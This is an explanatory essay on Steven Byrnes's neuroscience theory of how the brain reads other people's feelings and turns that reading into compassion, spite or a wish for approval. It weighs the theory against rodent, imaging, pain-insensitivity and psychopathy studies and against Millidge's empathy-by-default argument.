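There is good evidence that some neurons in the rat cingulate respond in a similar way to the rat's own pain and to another rat's, and that a rat needs this area to be working to catch another's distress. The human evidence is less direct, but it makes some sharing likely, at least of how unpleasant an experience is. None of this shows that sharing another's distress makes an animal care about the other. A rat that freezes when another rat gets a shock isn't helping it. Carrillo and colleagues think the shared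 distress may prepare the watching rat to face the same danger. They distinguish this contagion from empathy, which would require the rat to understand that the pain is another's. Keysers and Gazzola (2023) likewise report in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* that the distress rodents catch reflects how near a threat is, as well as how badly off the other animal is. Some rats do free or feed other rats, but they may have other reasons for doing so.

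Preston and de Waal note that as children grow up, they become less distressed by other people's distress and better at helping. This fits the view that people have to control a shared feeling before they can help, but not the simpler view that more sharing means more help.

Caring about someone may also cause people to share that person's feelings. In 2006, Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a game for money with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't, and then scanned the volunteers while the actors got shocks. The men's brains responded much less to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's. The men had presumably understood both players' pain equally well. If people share the feelings of those they already wish well, we can't tell from a correlation between sharing and kindness which produces the other.

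The best way to test whether sharing another person's feelings makes people help is to reduce the sharing and see whether they help less. Hartmann and colleagues in Vienna did this in 2022 with 90 volunteers, half of whom took a fake painkiller. The volunteers could squeeze a handgrip to spare another person electric shocks. Those who had taken the fake painkiller squeezed less hard, and they chose to help less often when squeezing would prevent only a few shocks. Across all the volunteers, those who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more.

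This is what we would expect if sharing pain motivates people to relieve it. But the placebo group didn't report significantly less empathy than the others this time. The drop in empathy that was supposed to connect the painkiller to the helping appeared only in a further statistical analysis. The volunteers may also have helped less because their own shocks had felt mild and they thought the other person could put up with a few more.

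## How a brain could read another's feelings through its own

Research on shared pain makes it likely that when Ana thinks about Ben's fear, some of the neurons that are active when she is afraid herself become active. But this doesn't explain how her inborn circuits respond to the right pattern in her cortex, which has no label, or how they react to the fear as Ben's instead of hers. Byrnes proposes a solution to both problems in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, much of which he rewrote in May 2026. He thinks this part of his theory is promising, but he is less confident about it than about the inborn detectors and the predictors.

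### Finding the concept of a feeling

The cortex learns about the body much as it learns about the outside world, by predicting the signals it receives. The body's signals come from interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state, including heartbeat, temperature and pain. Byrnes also includes the gentle strokes that C-tactile fibres detect, because the skin is an organ too. As the cortex gets better at predicting these signals, it forms concepts of feelings such as pain, fear and pleasure, which are unlabeled, like Ana's concept of Ben.

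To get around this, Byrnes uses another short-term predictor. Its context is the cortex's feeling concepts, and its supervisor is an inborn signal, such as the one for physiological arousal (a state of alertness in which the heart beats faster). It learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. At those moments, the concept of arousal turns on and off with the inborn signal, so it gains most of the weight. Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an "interoceptive concept finder" and compares it to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something. The finder doesn't need a concept that matches the signal exactly. Some cultures may have no concept of arousal as such, and the finder would then weight each feeling concept by how much arousal usually goes with it.

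Predicting a signal that the brain already has is useful because people often think about feelings they aren't having. If Ana considers giving a speech at a wedding, the finder can signal to her inborn circuits that the plan involves fear, before she has agreed to it. A brain would therefore benefit from a finder even if its owner never met anyone. For quick reactions to danger, Byrnes expects a second predictor that uses sights and sounds directly, and he sees no reason why a brain shouldn't have both.

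### Turning attention away from one's own body

Suppose Zoe comes into the office with her jaw clenched and snaps at the printer. Inborn detectors for faces and voices fire in Ana's brain and trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. This reflex turns Ana's eyes and thoughts towards Zoe, much as the orienting reflex would turn them towards a spider. It also turns Ana's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second.

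While Ana attends to her body, her feeling concepts have to fit its signals. If her heart is beating slowly and her muscles are loose, her concept of stress stays inactive. Once her attention leaves her body, her feeling concepts instead settle on whatever best fits the rest of what her cortex is representing, which is Zoe because of the reflex. Ana has learned that a clenched jaw goes with stress, so her concept of stress becomes weakly active, and the finder responds as it would if she were slightly stressed herself.

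The last step is a gate that lets the finder's output through only while the reflex is active, which happens only when Ana is thinking about someone else and not attending to her own body. An inborn circuit that receives the output can therefore treat it as how that person seems to feel, even though nothing in the output marks the stress as Zoe's.

Ben's message works the same way, except that his name triggers the reflex instead of a face or voice. It does so through a predictor that has learned which concepts go with the presence of a person. Ana's knowledge of what a bad scan means then activates her concept of fear, and the finder's output goes through the gate.

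Byrnes calls such a brief activation a transient empathetic simulation, though he admits that even this term may be an overstatement. Ana's model of the world only has to link the way Zoe looks to stress, so Ana doesn't have to imagine being Zoe or feel tension in her own jaw.

Ana has to learn that link too. Byrnes suggests that people notice themselves smiling when they are pleased, and later use the same link in reverse when they see someone else smile. But people can't see their own smiles without a mirror, so a baby would also have to connect what a smile feels like with what it looks like. Byrnes doesn't explain how, but ordinary learning could probably account for it. Babies might learn the connection from parents who smile back at them, and older children can learn it from what people tell them.

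The proposal also leads to a prediction that nobody seems to have tested. An itch or a toothache reliably draws attention to one's own body, so a person with a toothache should be worse at quickly reading others' feelings, even if they can still work out how someone feels by thinking about it.

#### Feelings, but not sights or thoughts

This mechanism can convey only states for which the Steering Subsystem has a signal, because a finder needs such a signal to learn from. Ana may work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but no inborn signal stands for saxophones, so a saxophone finder would have nothing to learn from, and no inborn circuit could use its output. The same is true of Zoe's beliefs. The reflex also draws Ana's attention to what she herself sees and hears. If anything, this would make it harder for her to imagine Zoe's point of view, for example to judge whether Zoe can see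 the moon from where she is standing.

Byrnes concludes that inborn social reactions can depend directly on how someone seems to feel but not on what they see or think, and he says this matches everyday experience. Pity for people who don't know how badly off they are seems to be an exception. Suppose a man is happily planning his wedding anniversary while his wife prepares to leave him. A reading of his present feelings should be pleasant, but his friends feel sorry for him. Byrnes could answer that the friends imagine how he will feel when he learns the truth, and that a finder can respond to an imagined future feeling as easily as to a present one. This answer is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to refute, because almost any thought about a person can lead to a thought about how they would feel.

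#### What changed in 2026

In the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, signs of another person turned on a "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes now prefers "reflex" because he means something fast and involuntary, like a startle, whereas "flag" suggested a lasting state. He also replaced his example of why learning must sometimes pause, in which a spider interrupts a daydream about Taylor Swift. He decided that he had described it badly and that it had little to do with reading other people's feelings.

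The 2024 version already had the predictor now called the "interoceptive concept finder", along with a second predictor that used visual concepts to predict the same arousal signal. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss, the visual predictor learns that meetings with her are stressful for oneself, while the interoceptive one responds only when she seems stressed.

The second predictor may not be so selective. After years of stressful meetings, an employee's concept of the boss will be strongly linked to the concept of stress, even on days when the boss is relaxed. Once attention leaves the body, that link could activate "stress" just as a clenched jaw could. For a correct reading, the cortex must represent the boss's current mood strongly enough to outweigh old associations. It presumably does so most of the time, since people can usually tell that a frightening person isn't frightened,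 but the theory assumes this ability without explaining it.

#### Where the parts might be

Nobody has identified any of these parts in a brain. Byrnes guesses that the reflex depends on one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, because those groups often take part in social behaviour. The finder might be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, but he also lists the insula, the precuneus and part of the nucleus accumbens, and says he doesn't really know. Acetylcholine or serotonin might help turn attention away from the body. He suggests looking for the reflex by finding an inborn face detector, following its outgoing connections and studying each target. This search is hard to start because researchers don't yet agree where the face detector is.

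The cingulate and the insula seem natural candidates for the finder, since both contain cells that respond to other people's or animals' pain. But the recordings from rats raise a problem for the proposal. A finder learns from one's own feelings and then has to respond to someone else's. Carrillo and colleagues' program could do this only when they limited it to cells that clearly responded both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. A finder's training would not favour such cells, because cells that respond only to one's own pain can predict it just as well. The finder would therefore need to get its input mostly from cells that respond to both. This is possible, because in Byrnes's proposal it receives concepts and not raw signals from the body, but nobody has shown that a brain separates the two in this way.

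### Why learning has to stop during the reading

Byrnes's model requires the finder to stop learning whenever attention is off the body. The reason is easiest to see with the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error.

Suppose the finder for pain has two features in its context. One is Ana's concept of pain, and the other is an "other person" feature, which is 1 when she is thinking about someone else and 0 otherwise. Her own bumps and burns keep the weight of "pain" at 1. When she sees Zoe burn her hand, "pain" becomes active at 0.5, so the finder's output is 0.5. But Ana isn't in pain herself, so her inborn pain signal is 0.

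If the finder were learning at that moment, its output of 0.5 would count as an error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight of "other person" would fall from 0 to –0.05, and the next time Ana saw Zoe in pain, the output would be 0.45. Each further episode would reduce the remaining output by another tenth.

| Times Ana has seen Zoe in pain | Weight of "other person" | Output for Zoe's pain, learning on | Output for Zoe's pain, learning off |
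|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | –0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | –0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | –0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 20 | –0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The weights in the table apply only if learning stays on. After twenty episodes, the finder would hardly respond to Zoe's pain. It would still output 1 for Ana's own pain, because the "other person" feature is off when she attends to herself. The finder would become more accurate about Ana's pain by losing its information about everyone else's. With learning off, the weights don't change, and the output stays at 0.5 however many people Ana sees get hurt.

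Defer-to-predictor mode can't prevent this loss, because Ana's inborn circuits receive good evidence about whether she is in pain and would override the prediction with a zero.

Another solution would be to keep the "other person" feature out of the finder's context, so that only the weight of "pain" could change. If Ana's own pains and other people's were equally frequent, that weight would settle at about 0.8, giving 0.8 for her own pain and 0.4 for Zoe's, which would preserve most of the reading. Byrnes once considered something similar but doubted that a brain could do it, presumably because so much of the cortex's activity depends on who a thought is about.

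Stories cause the same difficulty. When a person reads about a hero in a rage, their concept of rage is active, but their body may be only mildly angry or not angry at all. If the finder learned from such moments, it would learn the wrong relation between the concept and the body. Byrnes suggests three ways the brain might prevent this. The Steering Subsystem might set the error signal to zero, or it might send a separate signal that controls the learning rate, or cortical activity might simply be too weak to cause much learning when the senses aren't driving it. He has no evidence favouring any one of these.

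### Does empathy come for free?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that mammals get basic empathy without any special mechanism. The cortex builds a compressed model of the world, and a "reward model" learns to predict upcoming reward from the state of the cortex. Keeping separate copies of every concept for oneself and for others would take about twice the storage and data, so "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" will share much of their activity in the cortex. The reward model then generalizes from one's own pain to another's, so even an animal with purely selfish inborn rewards can come to find another's pain bad.

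Millidge thinks a second system, centred on the amygdala, makes the same kind of mistake when it predicts bodily reactions, which is why people wince at others' injuries. His theory implies that people should empathize more with those who resemble them. He points to findings that people empathize more with members of their own group, and with species more closely related to humans. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* offers a similar account, in which humans built their models of themselves from circuits that evolved to model other apes.

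In the worked example, Millidge's argument explains the top row of the table, where the overlap between Ana's pain and Zoe's gives an output of 0.5 before any learning about the difference. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that, in effect, the other rows follow as learning proceeds. Tofu and feta are both pale foods that people pick up with a fork, but this resemblance doesn't make adults who like tofu like feta too, because one bite is enough to teach them the difference. Eating tofu also differs from watching a friend eat it, because only eating it relieves one's own hunger. Similarly, a baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but that hug brings the baby no reward, so the reward model soon corrects the mistake.

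Byrnes first raised this objection in a comment on Millidge's essay, using the example of watching someone eat chocolate. Another commenter wasn't sure the example worked, because adults don't imagine the taste whenever they see someone eating chocolate. If anything, this supports Byrnes, since it suggests that the overlap does lose its effect when nothing protects it. Byrnes then pointed out that another reaction does last, since adults still cringe when they see someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach.

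Byrnes has an explanation for lasting cringes, which might otherwise seem to support Millidge. A missing cringe can mean serious injury while an unnecessary one does almost no harm, so the brain probably learns very slowly from false alarms. If the learning rate in the worked example were 0.002 instead of 0.1, the finder's response to Zoe's pain would take about 350 episodes to halve. Spillover of this kind could therefore last for years without any special protection. Byrnes doubts that it could explain compassion, though, because people submit to torture and change their whole lives for the sake of others. He also guesses that the brain uses about 10,000 times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to decide whether to cringe, so it should be better at telling another's pain from one's own when it judges thoughts.

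Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with age and experience. When they keep it, he suspected, the brain detects the spillover and adds a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. This view is close to that of Byrnes, who in turn accepts that by default some neurons are shared between one's own happiness and someone else's. One commenter, in *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, suggested as a compromise that learned reward models provide only the potential for empathy.

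That compromise seems right. Byrnes has the better argument about what happens over time, at least if the brain's learning rule resembles the delta rule. But he has shown only that the spillover needs some protection from unlearning if it is to last, not that his combination of attention and paused learning provides it.

### Is her happiness enough like mine?

A reader told Byrnes that the thought "she is happy" might resemble the thought "I am happy" without resembling the feeling of happiness, which is hard to put into words. The link between the thought "she is happy" and the feeling would then be so loose that unrelated thoughts would also trigger the feeling. Byrnes answered that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts but must share something, or people couldn't use one word for both or apply what they know about their own juggling to someone else's. He added that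 people can recognize things they have never tried to describe, such as a particular kind of battery compartment, so it shouldn't matter that feelings are hard to describe.

This shows that the two thoughts overlap, but not how much of the overlap is in the cells a finder uses. The rat recordings suggest that this part may be small. The reader also worried that loose links would let people cheer themselves up by pretending their friends were happy. Byrnes replied that people can't simply choose what to believe. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can't make themselves believe they are diving off Madagascar. Wishful thinking exists, but it works indirectly and doesn't always succeed.

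The same reader suggested that the brain might read feelings directly from faces. Inborn circuits could even respond to microexpressions, which are too slight or brief for most people to notice. Byrnes finds this unlikely because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also notes that people are very good at noticing things that trigger strong inborn reactions, such as a big spider or a ball flying at their face, so he would find it strange if microexpressions set off important reactions many times a day for years without people noticing them. He thinks a microexpression is just what remains of an inborn expression when someone tries to hide it.

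The second reply seems better than the first. Blind people can hear whether someone sounds cheerful or close to tears, so an inborn detector for tone of voice might do for them what a face detector does for others. But Ben's message contains neither a face nor a voice, so direct reading could explain Ana's reaction only if combined with a lot of learning.

Another critic, in the comments on Millidge's essay, doubted that people react to each other's inner states at all. When he imagined someone happy, he felt a reaction only after picturing her smiling and carefree, so he suspected that he was reacting to her behaviour. Byrnes asked him to imagine that a woman called Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. The thought is satisfying even if she is alone and never sees another human being, so the satisfaction can't come from her social behaviour. It also feels different to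 imagine Alice smiling because she is happy than to imagine her smiling to hide her misery.

The critic had also said that none of this felt to him like using his own emotions to understand someone else's. Byrnes wouldn't expect it to, because people recognize an emotion largely by how pleasant or unpleasant it is and how much arousal goes with it. If an inborn circuit changes these when the feeling belongs to someone else, the person won't recognize the result as the same emotion. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that introspection can provide little evidence for or against the theory.

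### People who have never felt pain

In people born unable to feel pain, a finder for pain can't learn because its supervisor never comes on. The weight of "pain" would stay at zero, and the sight of someone else's injury would produce no output from this finder. But these people feel fear and sadness, so their finders for other unpleasant states should work normally. If they have learned that injuries make people miserable, they should still get a reading that an injured person feels bad, though they might be less sure how bad.

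In Danziger's first study of such patients, *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), they tended to underestimate pain only when the victim's reaction was missing, which fits this fairly well.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned patients for a 2009 paper, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* In a passage in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), they say they had expected the patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex to respond less than usual to other people's pain, and the patients to rely on midline brain areas that help people take another's perspective. Contrary to the first prediction, the insula and mid-cingulate responded to observed pain in the patients as they did in people with normal pain, according to the review *Walking a fine line*.

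The results fit the second prediction better. A British Psychological Society digest reports that patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in the midline areas when they watched painful scenes. It reports no such relationship in the comparison group, which seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger describes the patients' empathy as far from automatic and suggests they may draw on emotional pain they have felt. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who wasn't part of the study, thinks similar brain areas may help people feel for a dog that has hurt its tail.

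These results count against any theory in which people need to have felt pain to respond to it in others. They are compatible with Byrnes's proposal if the patients' finders for fear or general displeasure produced the responses. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* lists other possibilities. The patients may have worked out what the victims felt by reasoning, which then activated the insula and cingulate, or these areas may respond to anything important. Growing up without pain may also have changed how the patients' brains developed.

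The first of these alternatives hardly conflicts with Byrnes's theory. In his theory, too, everything Ana knows about scans and illness helps to activate her concept of fear, and the finder responds only to the result. *Pain suffering and the self* likewise attributes such people's distress at seeing injuries to their thoughts about others' pain. But if the insula and cingulate respond to anything important, we can't learn anything about finders from the scans. A better test would be whether the patients' fast reactions to an injury distinguish pain from other kinds of misery, since Byrnes's theory predicts that they don't.

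### Offenders who empathize when asked

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main signs include callousness and a lack of remorse. In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands getting hurt. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes three conditions, in which the offenders watched the films without instructions, watched them while imagining what the person felt, and experienced the same things on their own hands. Without instructions, the offenders' brain activity while watching overlapped less with the activity their own pain produced than it did in other people. When they were told to imagine the person's feelings, the overlap was similar to other people's. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* is more cautious, and says only that the instruction made the difference between the groups smaller.

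This result fits Byrnes's proposal if these offenders have normal feeling concepts and finders but a weak social attention reflex. The instruction would then have made them do deliberately what the reflex does automatically in other people. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also cites research that links psychopathy to trouble taking other people's perspectives automatically, even when the ability to do so deliberately is intact.

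The result is harder to reconcile with Millidge's view of psychopathy. He thinks psychopaths have poor learned links from their concepts to their rewards and bodily reactions, and that their lack of empathy is one consequence. Asking someone to imagine another person's feelings shouldn't repair these links. This isn't strong evidence against him, though, because overlap on a scan doesn't measure reward.

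Meffert's study also doesn't show that psychopaths lack a special reflex for responding to people. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most experiments only record reactions during passive watching or listening, so a weak reaction doesn't show that someone is incapable of a stronger one. Psychopaths may pay less attention to emotional things in general, or they may not be motivated to respond. Either could explain Meffert's results without a special reflex for people. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by testing whether a sudden voice or direct gaze draws psychopaths' thoughts away from their own bodies less than it does for others, while a spider or a loud noise affects both groups equally.

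Being able to read someone's pain on request doesn't make a person kind. Byrnes gives the example of a torturer who is very good at putting herself in her victim's place and uses this to hurt him more. Her brain may pass the same reading through the same gate as a nurse's. If so, whatever makes the nurse want to help must come after the gate.

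## How the reading becomes compassion, spite or a wish for approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that another circuit in the Steering Subsystem turns the reading of someone's feelings into a reward. He calls it the "compassion / spite circuit" because he thinks it makes people wish their friends well and their enemies ill. He is less confident in this part of his theory than in the earlier parts, and calls it speculative and at best oversimplified.

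The circuit combines three signals, P, F and A. P is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, according to a finder that has learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure. F ranges from enemy (negative) to friend (positive). A positive F makes the other person feel like someone on the same team, a slightly negative F produces dislike, and an extremely negative F produces an urge to attack them immediately.

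A is one's own arousal at the moment of noticing or thinking about the person. It can rise and fall within half a second, unlike the slower changes that make people more alert in the morning than in the afternoon. Byrnes treats it as a measure of how much is at stake. For example, he feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel.

The simplest rule that fits this description is:

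reward = F × A × P

Byrnes doesn't give an equation, so this is a simplification of his diagrams. Let F and P run from –1 to 1 and A from 0 to 1, and suppose Ben's message gives P = –0.6.

| Who is frightened | F | A | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 0.8 | 0.5 | –0.6 | –0.24 |
| A friend with whom more is at stake | 0.8 | 1 | –0.6 | –0.48 |
| An enemy | –0.8 | 0.5 | –0.6 | +0.24 |

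If Ben is Ana's friend, the thought of his fear is unpleasant to her, and doubling the arousal makes it twice as unpleasant. If she hates him, the same reading gives her pleasure, which is schadenfreude. If she hates him and he is happy instead (P = 0.6), the reward is –0.24, and she has a motive to spoil his mood.

### From a bad feeling to a wish to help

Feeling bad about Ben's fear is different from wanting to relieve it. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires, which are learned concepts that seem good because they were active just before a reward. Suppose Ana imagines Ben alone with his bad news and then imagines herself sitting beside him. If he seems much less unhappy in the second thought, say P = –0.1, the reward rises from –0.24 to –0.04, so she looks up trains to visit him. After enough experiences like this, she wants Ben to be well for its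 own sake.

For this to work, a thought alone has to produce a real reward signal. Byrnes therefore thinks some short-term predictors feed into the reward circuit. Otherwise, people could escape their fear of a nearby spider by closing their eyes. With these predictors, Ana's concern for Ben can last while he is in another city.

The formula also predicts that helping will feel like relief. If Ana calms Ben down completely, P rises to 0 and the reward returns to 0, its value before his message arrived. But people often feel better than that after helping someone. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval.

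A single number for F is probably too simple. Byrnes expects one group of neurons for "friend" and another for "enemy", each suppressing the other, roughly as the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness. Each group could then have its own separate effects, just as hunger makes animals more tolerant of pain. He also thinks extreme arousal can be unpleasant whatever the other person feels, so multiplying by A is too simple when A is very high.

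### What makes someone a friend

The theory depends heavily on F, because the same reading leads to compassion or spite depending on F's sign. Byrnes admits that he is hazy about how the brain sets F. He suggests that it shifts a little towards "friend" if thinking about someone tends to coincide with feeling good, and towards "enemy" if it tends to coincide with feeling bad. He expects many other inborn circuits to affect F.

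On this suggestion, Ana enjoys Ben's happiness because he is a friend, and he is a friend because she enjoys thinking about him. Byrnes argues that this is not circular, because people can come to seem good for reasons unrelated to their feelings, just as a sweater or a computer can. If Ana is hungry and Ben gives her food, the thought of Ben becomes pleasant without involving F. That pleasure can then move F towards "friend", and Ben's happiness becomes rewarding only after that.

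This answers the charge of circularity. But by Byrnes's own suggestion, a friend's suffering should still push him towards "enemy", because the circuit makes thinking about him unpleasant. Some friendships do end this way, and Byrnes considers it normal to drift away from a friend who is always miserable. But many people nurse a sick parent or partner for years without coming to hate them. The theory doesn't yet specify whether the good years count for much more than the bad ones or something else keeps F positive.

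One reader of Byrnes's work supposed that a stranger starts at about zero until we find a way to judge them. The formula would then give no reward for a stranger's feelings, yet people often feel sorry for strangers. So probably either the default is slightly positive or people very quickly find some reason to treat a suffering stranger as a friend. Byrnes thinks F can generalize, so someone who resembles people who have been good to us will probably feel like a friend.

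He uses this kind of learning to explain why people blame those who get involved with a problem but don't solve it. From childhood on, people learn that it is good to have someone around who is upset by their troubles, because that person will help. They also learn to judge whether someone is like this from how that person behaves around suffering. If Alice chats calmly with Bob while he is in a terrible situation and then leaves, anyone who cares about Bob will tend to see her as an enemy, even if she made his life slightly better. They don't blame someone who never met Bob, because they can't tell how she would have reacted.

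#### Envy of a friend

A commenter on *Social drives 1* pointed out that people sometimes feel envy when a friend wins an award, even though the formula predicts pleasure when F and P are both positive. Byrnes replied that he no longer thinks envy comes from a social drive. If Sally is drinking juice and he can't have any, seeing her reminds him of a pleasure he is missing. A juice shortage at lunchtime would frustrate him in the same way if he were alone. The frustration may then turn him against Sally, because she seems to be causing it.

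This explanation works well for juice, but less well when a person envies a friend's award that they would never have wanted if the friend hadn't won it.

#### Friendly rats

Some evidence from rats suggests that helping depends on a setting like F. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from a restraint, but only when they felt friendly towards them. Byrnes found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm a rat they hate, apart from fixed patterns of threat and attack. So rats may have only the compassionate half of the circuit, and their helping may not depend on reading another rat's feelings.

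### How the same circuit produces a wish to be liked

We want other people to be happy, but we also want them to be happy with us. Byrnes argues that the second wish needs no extra mechanism, even though P carries no information about what the other person is pleased about, because the circuit is most active when that person is paying attention to us.

Eye contact is his clearest example. He thinks the brainstem contains an inborn detector for it, which would fit the finding that newborns look longer at faces with a direct gaze. If Ana hears Zoe's voice down the corridor, Zoe may not know that Ana is there, but if Zoe looks Ana in the eye, Zoe is almost certainly thinking about her. The same is true when Zoe turns to face Ana, even in sunglasses, or walks up and says "hey". Each of these actions triggers Ana's social attention reflex, so Ana's brain reads Zoe's feelings while Zoe is thinking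 about her.

Suppose F = 0.8 and Zoe seems fairly pleased, with P = 0.5. If Zoe is looking at Ana, A might be 1, and the reward is 0.4. If Zoe is chatting to someone else and Ana overhears, A might be 0.2, and the reward is 0.08. Ana's brain would learn to value Zoe's pleasure five times as much when Zoe is attending to her. In practice the difference could be even larger, because Byrnes thinks the reflex may fire once a second or more during a conversation.

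This rewards Ana when Zoe is pleased while paying attention to her, even if Zoe is pleased about something else, such as it being Friday. Ana can't control those other causes, so ordinary learning could probably correct for this by gradually teaching her which of her own actions make Zoe look pleased.

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about oneself.

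| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting them to be happy with oneself |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight with them |

These four names describe groups of situations rather than separate drives. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but he points out that there was no particular reason to expect this and that evolution could equally have produced two, three or seven.

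Arousal also affects whose approval people want most. Byrnes now thinks that how much seems to be at stake matters more than how much they like the other person, provided that person isn't an enemy. He used to think that people want to be liked by those they like. A compliment from a boss can make someone's day even if they like the boss only mildly. Byrnes's nine-year-old longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolized him.

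### Punishing an unfair player

The theory's boldest claim is that another person's pain becomes rewarding when F is negative. The best-known relevant experiment is in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others* (Singer, Seymour and colleagues, 2006). Men who watched two players get painful shocks responded less to the one who had played unfairly.

Both sexes showed activity in pain-related brain areas when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the men had more activity in areas that respond to reward, including the nucleus accumbens, and this activity was higher in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. The women, by contrast, still responded to the unfair player's pain even though they disliked that player, according to the review *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality*.

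The men's results look much like the third row of the first table, in which an enemy's suffering produces a positive reward. The game also changed the men's reactions within a single experiment, which suggests that something like F can shift quickly in response to how people behave.

These results don't fit Byrnes's theory as well as they first seem to, though. In the theory, F changes what the brain does with the reading but leaves the reading the same. A man who hates the unfair player should still get P = –0.6 and then enjoy it. The drop in insula and cingulate activity would be expected if that activity reflects how unpleasant the man finds the sight, but not if it reflects the reading. Byrnes could also say that the men paid less attention to a player they disliked. The scans can't distinguish these possibilities, and activity in the nucleus accumbens doesn't prove that someone is feeling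 pleasure.

The women's responses are harder to explain. They disliked the unfair player, so F should have been lower for them too. Perhaps it fell without becoming negative, but nobody measured F separately from the responses it is supposed to explain. The sex difference may not be reliable, since it comes from only 16 people of each sex. In a press release on Newswise, the researchers say they need to confirm it in larger studies, and that the design may have favoured men because the punishment was physical rather than psychological or financial.

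### The surrendering enemy

The same commenter who asked about envy also objected that people often feel compassion for their enemies. He cited a survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross in Afghanistan after two decades of war. In it, 65% of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they wouldn't. For a wounded fighter who had done the same, 63% said they would help and 33% said they wouldn't.

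Byrnes replied that F depends on what one is thinking about a person at that moment, so it isn't fixed for each person. In his example, someone says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader. Byrnes suggests that F flips from "enemy" to "friend" halfway through the sentence. A soldier could likewise hate the man who killed his brother and, a second later, see him as a frightened boy with his hands up. People also have some control over what they attend to, and they tend to choose the view that feels better overall, which can depend on whether they take pride in being merciful or ruthless.

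The commenter found this sensible but worried that Byrnes was adding parts to the theory as he went along. The commenter proposed attaching sensors to people's faces to measure activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning, while prompting them to think alternately of what is admirable and what is blameworthy about the same person. If F can have only one sign at a time, the two sets of muscles should tense alternately, not together. Byrnes doubted that this would settle the question, because nobody can be sure what a volunteer is thinking, and two quick expressions in a row could look like one mixed expression. He said he knew the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and that much of his reply was early brainstorming.

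His answer is plausible as a description of mixed feelings, but if F can change sign within a second, almost any reaction to an enemy is compatible with the theory. We could explain compassion by a positive F at that moment and pleasure by a negative one. Testing the theory requires a way to measure F independently of the reaction.

The survey is also an imperfect test of compassion. It recorded what people said they would do, and the ICRC reports that respondents cited strict Islamic guidelines on the treatment of captured fighters and rewards for those who follow them. Someone could spare a prisoner out of duty while still hating him. The survey also doesn't support a general rule that women are gentler towards enemies, since 35% of women said that captured fighters could be tortured, compared with 25% of men.

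### Why compassion and the wish for approval vary separately

If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people who have more of one should generally have more of the other. Byrnes's impression from everyday life is that they often don't. Some people are desperate to be liked but don't seem much moved by others' troubles, and some are the reverse.

He attributes this to when the circuit fires as well as how strongly. In his example, a woman called Phoebe hardly reacts to someone at the edge of her vision or to a distant conversation, but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye or speaks to her. Nearly all her rewards from the circuit therefore come when other people are thinking about her, so she learns to want their approval much more than their happiness in general.

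Byrnes thinks that many autistic people have the opposite pattern. On his account, their arousal is easy to trigger, so they react often and strongly to people in the background. Eye contact, or someone deliberately seeking their attention, can raise their arousal to an overwhelming level, so they learn to avoid such contact. The circuit is then used often when other people are thinking about something else, but rarely when other people are thinking about the autistic person. Autistic people with this pattern would end up with fairly typical compassion and spite but an unusually weak wish for approval. Byrnes adds that autism takes many forms and that he may have misunderstood the pattern he is trying to explain.

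Low arousal in every situation should weaken all the rewards from the circuit while leaving drives such as hunger at normal strength. If A were 0.05 instead of 0.5, Ben's fear would give Ana a reward of –0.024, and praise would affect her just as little. Byrnes therefore favours low arousal as a simple explanation of psychopathy. It could also help explain why offenders who can recognise someone's pain when asked still don't care about it.

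He has also guessed that thrill-seekers and extraverts, whom he expects to have weaker arousal responses, have a stronger desire for status, relative to their compassion, than other people do. He says he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

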